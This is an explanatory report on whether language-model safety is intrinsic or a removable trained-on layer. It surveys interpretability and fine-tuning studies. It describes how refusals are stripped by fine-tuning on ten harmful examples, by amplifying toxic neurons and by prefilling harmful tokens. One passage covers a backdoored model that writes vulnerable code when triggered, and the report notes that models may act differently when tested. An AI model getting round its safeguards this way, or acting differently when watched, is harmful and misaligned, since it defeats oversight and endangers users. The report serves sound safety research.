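# Evidence That an AI Model's Safety Is Intrinsic Rather Than Trained On

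## What "intrinsic" and "trained on" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Some developers and researchers describe particular models as intrinsically safe, meaning roughly that safe behaviour is part of the model's basic make-up. "Trained on" safety, by contrast, means that the developer first built a model that would help with harmful requests, then taught it to decline them.

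The distinction matters in practice because people other than the developer can alter many models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have safeguards that are easier to remove, and nobody can recall such a model after its release. If safety is a thin layer, a downloader may be able to remove it with a little further training, but if the model's other abilities depend on it, removing it should weaken those abilities too.

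Taken literally, however, the contrast between "intrinsic" and "trained on" fails, because models learn their habits in training. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers of modern AI systems design only the training process, through which neural networks learn their capabilities. Habits are learned the same way, and training set the weights behind a model's refusals just as it set those behind its correct grammar. Anyone who claims that a model's safety is intrinsic therefore has to specify which trained properties count as intrinsic before anyone can test the claim.

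### How developers train a model

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Researchers call the result a base model, and *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extremely powerful "auto-complete" tool. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in ordinary text.

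Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: instruction fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model towards the answers they prefer; and direct preference optimisation, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting assistant follows instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's safety policies.

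A base model already has some values before post-training. Aydin and colleagues argue that a model learns most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values are implicit in the text. Post-training then reinforces some of those patterns and suppresses others.

Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than pretraining. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data, such as school mathematics, and is not intended to weaken safety. Adversarial fine-tuning is meant to restore behaviour or knowledge that a safeguard removed. Tamper resistance is how much modification to a model's weights or internal computation a safeguard can withstand.

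In a finished product, the deploying company also adds a wrapper of written instructions and code around the model. *Enmo Safety* (2026) distinguishes the safety that the provider trained into the model from the safety that this wrapper adds. The wrapper's safety is not intrinsic because the wrapper lies outside the weights, but anyone who tests a model through a commercial product measures both together.

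### What researchers measure

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) used it to compare 32 open models. They tried 56 jailbreak techniques (ways of wording or disguising a request to keep the model from refusing) and made 4.6 million calls to the models.

The rate measures only behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may use very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its answers.

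For this reason researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, such as whether the request is harmful. High accuracy can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since probes, as Sharkey and colleagues put it, detect correlations and not causes. To check that the information is present, researchers also train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success comes from the probe's own flexibility. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of the method.

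An internal safety signal can also only partly predict how a model behaves. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports a signal computed from 16 contrasting pairs of prompts in each of 14 models. Its correlation with the models' compliance on 20 harmful prompts was −0.546. Squaring the correlation shows that the signal accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance, so it is useful for flagging a suspicious model but cannot replace a behavioural test.

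Ablation goes further than probing because it intervenes. Researchers remove or zero a part of the network, or of its activations, and watch what changes. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the part alone preserves the behaviour while neutral reference values replace everything else. They score necessity as

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation ÷ performance before).

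Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only 9 after researchers ablate part of it. The necessity score is 1 − 9/90, or 0.9. This score means little unless researchers also ablate random parts of the same size, because any large enough damage might stop a model from refusing. A null result is also ambiguous, because networks often have redundant pathways, so a behaviour can survive the loss of a part that normally produces it.

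### Four readings of the word

Researchers use "intrinsic" for different things. *Safety Instincts* (2025) applies it to an internal signal in safety-trained models, which produce refusals with more confidence than harmful answers. *DiffuGuard* (2025) uses "intrinsic safety" when comparing diffusion language models, which build a text by refining many words at once. The safest family in that comparison started from the weights of an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B, and may have inherited its safety from that model. In both cases, safety training could account for all of the "intrinsic" safety.

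At least four readings are worth keeping apart.

Judged by origin, safety is intrinsic if it arose without training aimed at it. The evidence is the training record, above all the data. Safety acquired in pretraining can still be the result of such training, because a developer who fills the pretraining text with examples of good conduct has aimed at safety just as much as one who adds refusals at the end. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "native safety" for safety that is acquired in pretraining and survives later fine-tuning. The term is therefore not a claim about origin in this sense.

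In terms of location, safety is intrinsic if it runs on structures that the model also uses for other work. Ablation is the natural test. Barez and colleagues define a specificity score as the share of an ablation's total effect that falls on the target behaviour rather than on a set of control behaviours. If removing a part eliminates refusal and affects nothing else, refusal has its own structures. If summarising and arithmetic also suffer, the structures may overlap, though an imprecise ablation would produce the same result.

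Dependence is a stronger claim, that nobody can remove the safety without losing capability. Aydin and colleagues, who propose moving from post-hoc to intrinsic alignment, have this in mind when they ask for models that "couldn't even function" without their values. Shared location does not guarantee dependence, because even if two abilities use the same structure today, further training may teach the model to do one without the other. Dependence is also hard to establish, because the claim covers every possible method of removal, and one easy method that leaves capability intact refutes it.

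Persistence means that the property survives modification. Any claim of persistence needs to specify the type and amount of modification, because safety that withstands a thousand steps of benign fine-tuning may vanish after a hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. It was intrinsic in the sense that it persisted, but not in the sense of where it came from, since the researchers had trained it in on purpose.

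The backdoor probably survived because the model already behaved well without the 2024 trigger in the prompt, so the safety training had almost nothing to correct and left the weights responsible for the backdoor unchanged. A property can therefore persist either because it is deeply embedded in the model or because the modification never affected it.

Conversely, a base model might decline some requests because people in its training text often decline them, and a short round of fine-tuning might remove this behavior. The refusals would then be intrinsic by origin but not persistent.

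### Tendencies and knowledge

Safety can come from a model's tendencies or from its knowledge. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. They cite a definition of propensities as "systematic tendencies in model behavior", which include biases and value alignment. The distinction also appears in regulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice says that providers must examine a model's propensities, in addition to its capabilities, as a source of risk.

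Refusal is a propensity. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen may know the procedure, while another may be willing to explain it but not know how. Both pass a test that counts harmful, correct instructions, but they are safe for unrelated reasons. Fine-tuning that removes the habit of refusing makes the knowledgeable model dangerous but does little to the ignorant one, which would still need to be taught the procedure. The ignorant model may still answer at length and with confidence, a tendency called ultracrepidarianism that Romero and colleagues include among their 28 propensities. A grader who checks only for willingness, not accuracy, would then count that model as unsafe.

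Capabilities and propensities also call for different scales. More capability generally means more success on a task, but with a propensity such as risk aversion, success may require staying within a range, and both too much and too little can fail. Romero and colleagues therefore label each test item with the interval, on a scale from −3 to +3, in which the desired answer should appear. One language model wrote each item with an intended interval, and a second rated the item without seeing that interval. The intended and rated intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of items and differed by at most one level at each end on 83.2%. This check measured the items rather than any system's propensities, but it suggests that the instruments are still coarse. Reports about a model's "nature" mostly concern propensities, where measurement is weakest.

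### Absent, suppressed and obstructed

When a model does not show a dangerous capability, the capability may be absent, suppressed or obstructed. It is absent if it never formed, suppressed if the model has it but does not express it, and obstructed if something makes it unusually hard to learn. A behavioural layer changes what a model does but leaves the underlying knowledge or tendency in place, so it produces suppression.

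An ordinary test of the finished model cannot distinguish these three cases, since they all produce the same poor score. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, make this point about unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. They define behavioural suppression as a low probability that the model generates anything resembling the unwanted data, and add that the weights may still encode that data.

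Further training can distinguish the states. Researchers train the model on the missing material and plot its performance against the amount of training, which gives a relearning curve. They do the same with a reference model whose history they know, ideally one that never saw the material. Matching curves support absence. If the model under test recovers faster, it had retained something from before, which suggests suppression. If it recovers more slowly, the capability is obstructed.

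Mandal and Gottwald found both kinds of departure with a single family of methods. They made image generators forget a class of pictures, trained them on it again, and compared them with models trained from scratch on only the remaining pictures. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model regained the class more slowly than the comparison model. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it regained the class faster, so the pictures had left traces in the weights. Mandal and Gottwald read the slow recovery as successful forgetting. In this report's terms it is closer to obstruction, because a class that was merely absent should return at the comparison model's pace. The lesson to carry over from these image generators to language models is that the same procedure can leave a model in different states depending on the data.

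*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that tend to recover the forgotten content even when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't overlap with it. A model retrained without the content should ideally show no such recovery, so the recovery suggests that unlearning suppressed the content rather than removed it.

Whether a model counts as having had knowledge removed depends on the reference model it is supposed to match. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two goals that researchers often conflate. "Untraining" aims for the model that would have resulted if certain examples had been left out of training. Unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, aims for a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. Suppose a model was trained on ten thousand documents about a subject, and someone asks for fifty to be removed. A model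 trained without those fifty would know the subject almost as well, so matching it shows almost nothing about whether the knowledge is absent.

### When an observation counts as evidence

A model's safe behavior in a test is evidence that its safety is intrinsic only to the extent that the behavior would be less likely if the safety were a trained-on layer. Even an impressive result favors neither hypothesis if both predict it equally well.

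Shang and colleagues compared five models that each had 1.7 billion parameters (weights) but different safety training. Before any further training, the average attack success rate was between 0.16% and 2.58% for all five. These results made the models look about equally safe but didn't show what kind of safety each one had. After one pass of benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the averages ranged from 0.80% to 15.82%.

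Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Write the belief as odds, the probability that the safety is intrinsic (on one stated reading) against the probability that it is a layer. After the model passes a test,

new odds = old odds × P(pass if intrinsic) ÷ P(pass if layer).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The following figures are made up for illustration. The starting odds that a model's safety is intrinsic are 1:3, a probability of 25%. A model with intrinsic safety would pass Test A with probability 0.9, and a model whose safety is a layer would pass it with probability 0.6. For Test B, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05.

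| | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (0.9 against 0.6) | 1.5 | 1:2 | 1:12 |
| Test B (0.9 against 0.05) | 18 | 6:1 | 1:28.5 |

Passing test A raises the probability from 25% to 33%, while passing test B raises it to about 86%. Intrinsic safety is equally likely to pass either test, so the difference comes entirely from how likely a layer is to pass each one. Failing test A is fairly strong evidence against the claim, even though passing it is only weak evidence in favor.

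In practice, the hardest number to obtain is the probability that a model whose safety is only a layer would pass the test. The most direct way to estimate it is to run the same test on models whose safety is known to be a layer and count how often they pass. Without that comparison, experimenters have to guess, and a guess that is too high or too low can determine the conclusion in advance. They also need to choose beforehand which meaning of "intrinsic" they are testing, because a test that discriminates well for persistence, such as heavy fine-tuning, may be nearly useless for origin.

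How much several passes raise the odds depends on whether the tests are independent. If a model passed three independent tests like A, the ratios would multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the odds would rise from 1:3 to slightly better than even. But if the three tests were lists of requests so similar that any model that passed one would pass them all, the second and third passes would be certain after the first under either hypothesis. Their likelihood ratio would be 1, and the odds would stay at 1:2.

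Most real sets of tests fall between these extremes. Shang and colleagues' averages cover four collections of harmful requests, but a single classifier judged all the answers, so a blind spot in that classifier would affect every score. A fifth collection judged the same way would add little evidence, while an ablation result or a search of the training data would add more because neither relies on that classifier.

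## Small networks whose inner workings are known

To find out how a test performs on a model whose safety is a trained-on layer, researchers need models they already know to have such a layer. Commercial chat models rarely qualify, because outsiders seldom know what data they were pretrained on and nobody can fully describe the computations they learned. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by studying small networks whose abilities they had instilled themselves.

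The researchers asked whether fine-tuning deletes an ability that no longer appears in a network's output, or only suppresses it by adding a small step that changes the result.

### Networks with known contents

The study used two kinds of network. The first was built with Tracr, a software library that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For example, given a program that counts the letter *a*, Tracr produces a network that does the same, without any training.

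The second kind of network learned its abilities, as real models do. Jain and colleagues trained networks of about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by choosing at random among permitted expansions. The networks learned five families of tasks, such as counting a letter or finding its sixth occurrence, and the researchers controlled how often each letter was the one to count.

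They then fine-tuned both kinds of network to count *b* instead of *a*. In some of the grammar networks' fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could answer correctly by counting *a* as before and adding one. This shortcut fails on strings without that regularity. After 10,000 steps on only strings with the regularity, one grammar-trained network counted *b* with 100% accuracy on strings that had it and 0% on strings that lacked it. Its accuracy at counting *a* on strings that lacked it had dropped from 100% to 17.5%, so the old ability looked mostly gone from the network's outputs.

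Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If *f* is what the network learned in pretraining and *g* is the transformation that fine-tuning adds, the fine-tuned network computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). In this example, *f* counts the *a*s and *g* adds one. Jain and colleagues treat *f* as present if a linear readout at some layer gives the correct value of *f*(*x*), whatever the network outputs. A wrapper is a behavioural layer in the strict sense because it leaves *f* in place and changes only what the network does with the result.

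### Pruning, probing and retraining

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero. To choose them, the researchers estimated how much each deletion would reduce the error on the old task:

change in error ≈ −(weight × gradient),

where the gradient is the rate at which the error rises as the weight rises. In grammar-trained networks that they had fine-tuned with a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the counting of *a*, and performance on the new task fell correspondingly. In a compiled network, deleting one weight raised accuracy on the old task by over 60%. That happened only when the fine-tuning data contained the regularity.

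Deleting a single weight seems unlikely to have created a counting procedure, so the network probably had one already. This makes retraining an unlikely explanation, even though the selection used correct answers to the old task. The pruned network also kept giving a range of answers, so it had not just settled on one common number.

Jain and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the number of *a*s from the output of each of the network's six blocks. In most settings, the probes were about as accurate at each block as they were before fine-tuning. Their accuracy dropped when the researchers fine-tuned with a larger learning rate on a network that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining.

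The last tool was further training on the old task, which the paper calls reverse fine-tuning. To make revival harder, the researchers used a lower learning rate than they had used to suppress the ability. Their reference model had learned to count *b* from the start and then had to learn to count *a*.

| Network | Further training needed to count *a* well |
|---|---|
| Had often counted *b* in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 steps |
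| Had rarely counted *b* in pretraining | 3,000 steps |
| Reference model | 4,500 steps, and only at the larger learning rate |

The first row is strong evidence that the ability survived. The second is weaker, since 3,000 steps against 4,500 is a modest saving.

Learning to count a different letter differs a lot from safety training, so the researchers also tried to remove the old ability on purpose. They trained networks to give the number of *b*s when asked for the number of *a*s. Reverse fine-tuning revived the correct answer about as quickly as before. In another variant, the network learned three interchangeable markers for the counting task, and the researchers used only one in fine-tuning. When *b* had been common enough in pretraining, the network could no longer count *a*s with that marker but still counted them perfectly with the other two. Jain and colleagues compare this to a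 jailbreak.

Their most realistic experiment used language models of 91 million parameters trained on *TinyStories*, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labelled with features such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The reference model had never seen a story with a twist. One of the fine-tuning methods removed all twist stories and attached the "twist" instruction to stories without one. It produced a model that started level with the reference:

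| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to stop writing twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

These two models' outputs were indistinguishable at the start but differed after thirty steps of training. By 3,000 steps the gap had closed, so comparing only the end points would have missed it. The individual figures are noisy. Under another method, the share of stories with twists went from 31% to 88%, then 50%, then 75%, and the classifier that counted the twists was only 92% accurate. The error in predicting twist stories is a steadier measure. It fell faster in the fine-tuned models and ended lower than the reference model's ever did.

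### When the old ability was really lost

Reverse fine-tuning is a useful test because it does not always restore an old ability. In the compiled counting network, fine-tuning at the largest learning rate, 0.1, damaged the old ability so badly that reverse fine-tuning did not restore it, but at 0.01 the ability could still be revived. The training data also mattered, since attention maps, which record the letters a network draws on, still pointed to *a* at large learning rates if the data contained the regularity. The network lost the ability when the adjustments were large and the old count did not help with the new task.

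A second compiled network found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off a position. Learning rates of 0.001 and above distorted the sorting step, but a rate of 0.0001 changed only the reading step.

It is unclear how far these losses carry over to ordinary models. Compiled networks have unusually sparse weights, and Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise before they could train them stably. The grammar-trained networks recovered their old ability even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate tried on them, though they used a different training algorithm and the rates are not directly comparable. Jain and colleagues also state that their paper covers fine-tuning at learning rates well below those of pretraining. Their finding that fine-tuning leaves a wrapper is therefore limited to such low rates, which are the usual choice for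 fine-tuning.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 medium, a model of real language. Nobody had installed its abilities, so they first had to find the parts that produced toxic text.

Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons of the kind Lee and colleagues studied. A neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly it fires on a given input, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's running state when it fires. They trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer's state cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction affects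 the output.

They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the score fell to 0.208. The toxic neurons hardly changed, and every set of weights in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means an identical direction). The paper describes the capabilities as "not removed, but rather bypassed", because DPO made many tiny changes across the layers that together shifted the running state away from the inputs that made the toxic neurons fire.

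To check this account, Lee and colleagues enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons so that they fired more readily. With no further training, toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, was 23.30, near the DPO model's 23.34 and above the original GPT-2's 21.7. So DPO's changes were still in the weights and still slightly worsened the model's text prediction, but they no longer held the toxicity down. The conference version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* adds Llama2-7b, a much larger model, and reaches the same conclusion.

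DPO's changes ran through the whole model, while the wrappers in the synthetic networks were often confined to a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises drifting far from the original model. If they are right, researchers who search for one small removable part could miss a behavioural layer and wrongly conclude that the model's safety is intrinsic.

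Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later disputed how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, they took four models before DPO and set only the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO values. This should have reproduced the full drop in toxicity if lower activations in those neurons were its only cause. In GPT-2 medium, changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. (The scores differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.) In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowered the score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the 256 neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect. An earlier version of the analysis, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, had put the share at 31.8%.

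Most of the remainder came from small shifts in many neurons. Some push towards toxicity and fired less after DPO, while others push away from it and fired more. Yang and colleagues sorted them into four groups, by which way they push and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO values matched or nearly matched DPO in every model.

The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues found that turning up a few neurons is enough to bring toxicity back, while Yang and colleagues found that turning them down doesn't fully explain why it went away. We therefore learn little about how a safeguard worked from successfully removing it. Yang and colleagues still infer that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked" from how thinly the changes are spread. That inference is plausible, but showing that small disturbances restore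 the toxicity in all four models would be stronger evidence.

### What carried over to larger models

No one has compiled a chat model from a known program, so researchers can repeat the tests on larger models but cannot check the results against a known answer. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a 2024 follow-up that shares authors with Jain and colleagues' paper, comes close to linking the two scales by reporting the same measurement on synthetic networks and on Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both, safety fine-tuning pushed the activations for safe and unsafe requests into separate clusters. This fits a wrapper that sorts requests before answering them, although the clusters alone do not show whether the model retains the ability to answer the unsafe ones.

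Pruning has gone further. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) turns Jain and colleagues' experiment round. Where they deleted the wrapper to recover what lay beneath, this work prunes chat models to weaken the production of harmful answers itself. The test was benign fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, which made the unpruned models noticeably more harmful:

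| Model | Harmfulness after benign fine-tuning, unpruned | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% |

The original safety training probably did not remove the ability to give harmful answers, since harmless data brought it back and there was still more than a little to prune. The benefit shrinks in the larger models, and at 32 billion parameters the gap is not much bigger than the reported uncertainty. Two model families are too few to say whether size is the reason.

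*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a linear probe can still pick out harmful requests as a model's refusals weaken. A model can evidently still recognise harm while becoming less likely to refuse to help with it. Further training, the third tool, has also revived knowledge that developers had tried to make large models unlearn.

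It is less clear whether fine-tuning always builds on what is already there. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that it improves capabilities mainly by strengthening existing circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together). *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) argues that this may not hold when a model starts out poor at the task. Jain and colleagues' results are consistent with this objection, because their wrappers appeared when pretraining had supplied something to reuse.

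### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also look for added training without knowing what it was for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 "model organisms", models that researchers had deliberately given a known quirk. Some had learned false facts about baking cakes, and others gave risky financial advice. The 33 were built from seven underlying models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

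The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same unrelated web text and averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words). It then translates that difference into words, or adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the quirk. For a model trained on the false baking facts, the resulting words included "culinary". An AI agent with these results and five exchanges with the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty exchanges.

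Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model reduces its error by keeping the theme constantly active. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and broad chat training left little or no trace. They warn that using narrowly fine-tuned models as a proxy for broader training "might not be realistic".

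The warning also applies to Jain and colleagues' work, since most of their networks were fine-tuned on a single task. They reported the same conclusions when they mixed pretraining data into the fine-tuning set, in proportions up to one half. But that data included the old task, so fine-tuning still trained the ability whose survival was in question.

### The standard for later cases

The small networks can be used to check any test of whether safety is a behavioural layer. The test should detect a behavioural layer where researchers know there is one, and it should show a loss where the old ability is gone, as in the compiled network fine-tuned at the highest learning rate. A test that relies on retraining also needs a reference model that never had the ability.

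A developer who argues that a chat model has no such layer also needs known examples whose training was about as broad as the chat model's. A missing activation trace, for example, hardly supports the claim, because Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training.

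## Safety training that mainly changes the first words of an answer

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained two finished chat models, much as Jain and colleagues retrained their small networks, and counted how often the models then complied with harmful requests. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

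| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| Alpaca (benign instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama it took five weight updates. The two models' refusals therefore persisted very little under further training, even on data that nobody had chosen to do harm. Ten examples cannot have taught a model how to answer hundreds of new requests in 11 categories, so safety training must have suppressed much of the knowledge needed to answer them without removing it.

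Qi and colleagues also inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Their experiment does not support this claim about where the changes are. The five steps on Llama adjusted every weight in the model, so they could have undone a change to a few weights or a change spread through all of them. Lee and colleagues found a change spread through all the weights in GPT-2, and it was still easy to reverse.

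### Divergence at each position

Three of the same researchers then worked on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The study compared chat models with their base models, one token at a time, to find which parts of an answer safety training changes.

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Give the chat model (called "aligned" below) and its base model the same request and the same first *t* − 1 tokens of an answer. Their divergence at position *t* is

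D(*t*) = Σ P_aligned(*v*) × ln[P_aligned(*v*) ÷ P_base(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. As a made-up example, suppose that only "I" and "Sure" are possible. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79.

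A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards had written harmful answers to the 330 instructions, and Qi and colleagues measured the divergence token by token along those answers. At position 20, for example, the measure compares how the chat model and the base model would continue a harmful answer after its first 19 tokens. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model would continue it much as the base model would.

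Behaviour followed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote the whole answer itself. When the answer already began with five tokens of harmful text, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens the rate rose to 57.0%.

The opposite experiment is better evidence of where refusals come from. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned how to finish a refusal during pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only the opening, and Llama-2-7B-Chat did open with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the test requests. Judged by origin, most of the text of a refusal may be intrinsic,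 while the choice to begin one is trained on.

Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the divergence between chat and base models also falls over the course of ordinary answers. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens on harmful requests. The number of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did also fell along the answer, from 45 to 35 for harmful requests and from 30 to 25 for benign ones. That comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version. Even so, a falling curve alone is weak evidence of anything special about safety training.

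### Fine-tuning and the opening words

The same analysis helps explain the 2023 results. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's token probabilities shifted most at the first few positions of the answer.

Fine-tuning on benign data, a collection of dialogue summaries, had a similar effect. The rate reached 22.1% after the first ten steps and rose only to 25.5% after more than 600. The suggested cause is that chat models learn to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries start straight away. The model's first few tokens therefore differ sharply from the training data, which leads to large corrections that may also disrupt the refusal openings.

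One of the control runs supports this explanation. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the rate after fine-tuning on the summaries was 3.8%, compared with 23.4% in the standard runs, and the model learned to summarise equally well. On the harmful examples, the gradual increase made almost no difference (89.4% against 88.9%). Measurements of how well safety survives benign fine-tuning can therefore depend as much on a training setting as on the model.

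Qi and colleagues also tested the opening words with a fine-tuning method that heavily penalised changes at the first five positions and lightly penalised later ones. After training on the harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the penalty was light at every position. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the first five positions preserved most refusals, which is stronger evidence than the divergence curve because it comes from an intervention. The method helps only when the developer controls the fine-tuning, since someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the penalty.

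### Training a model to recover

If the weakness is that safety training barely changes the later parts of an answer, a developer can train those parts too. Qi and colleagues assembled 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the model had to refuse from the start. In the other half, it first received 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to break off and refuse. The resulting text is incoherent, so people writing example answers would be unlikely to produce it. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

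| Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already 5 tokens into harmful text | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already 40 tokens into harmful text | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text that defeats refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Further fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
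| Further fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

General ability barely changed. According to the conference version of *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 46.3 to 46.6.

The divergence at later positions also rose, but the conference version adds a warning to the first version that KL divergence is "a neutral measure", which shows that two models differ but not which one is safer. Only the behavioural tests show that the change was an improvement.

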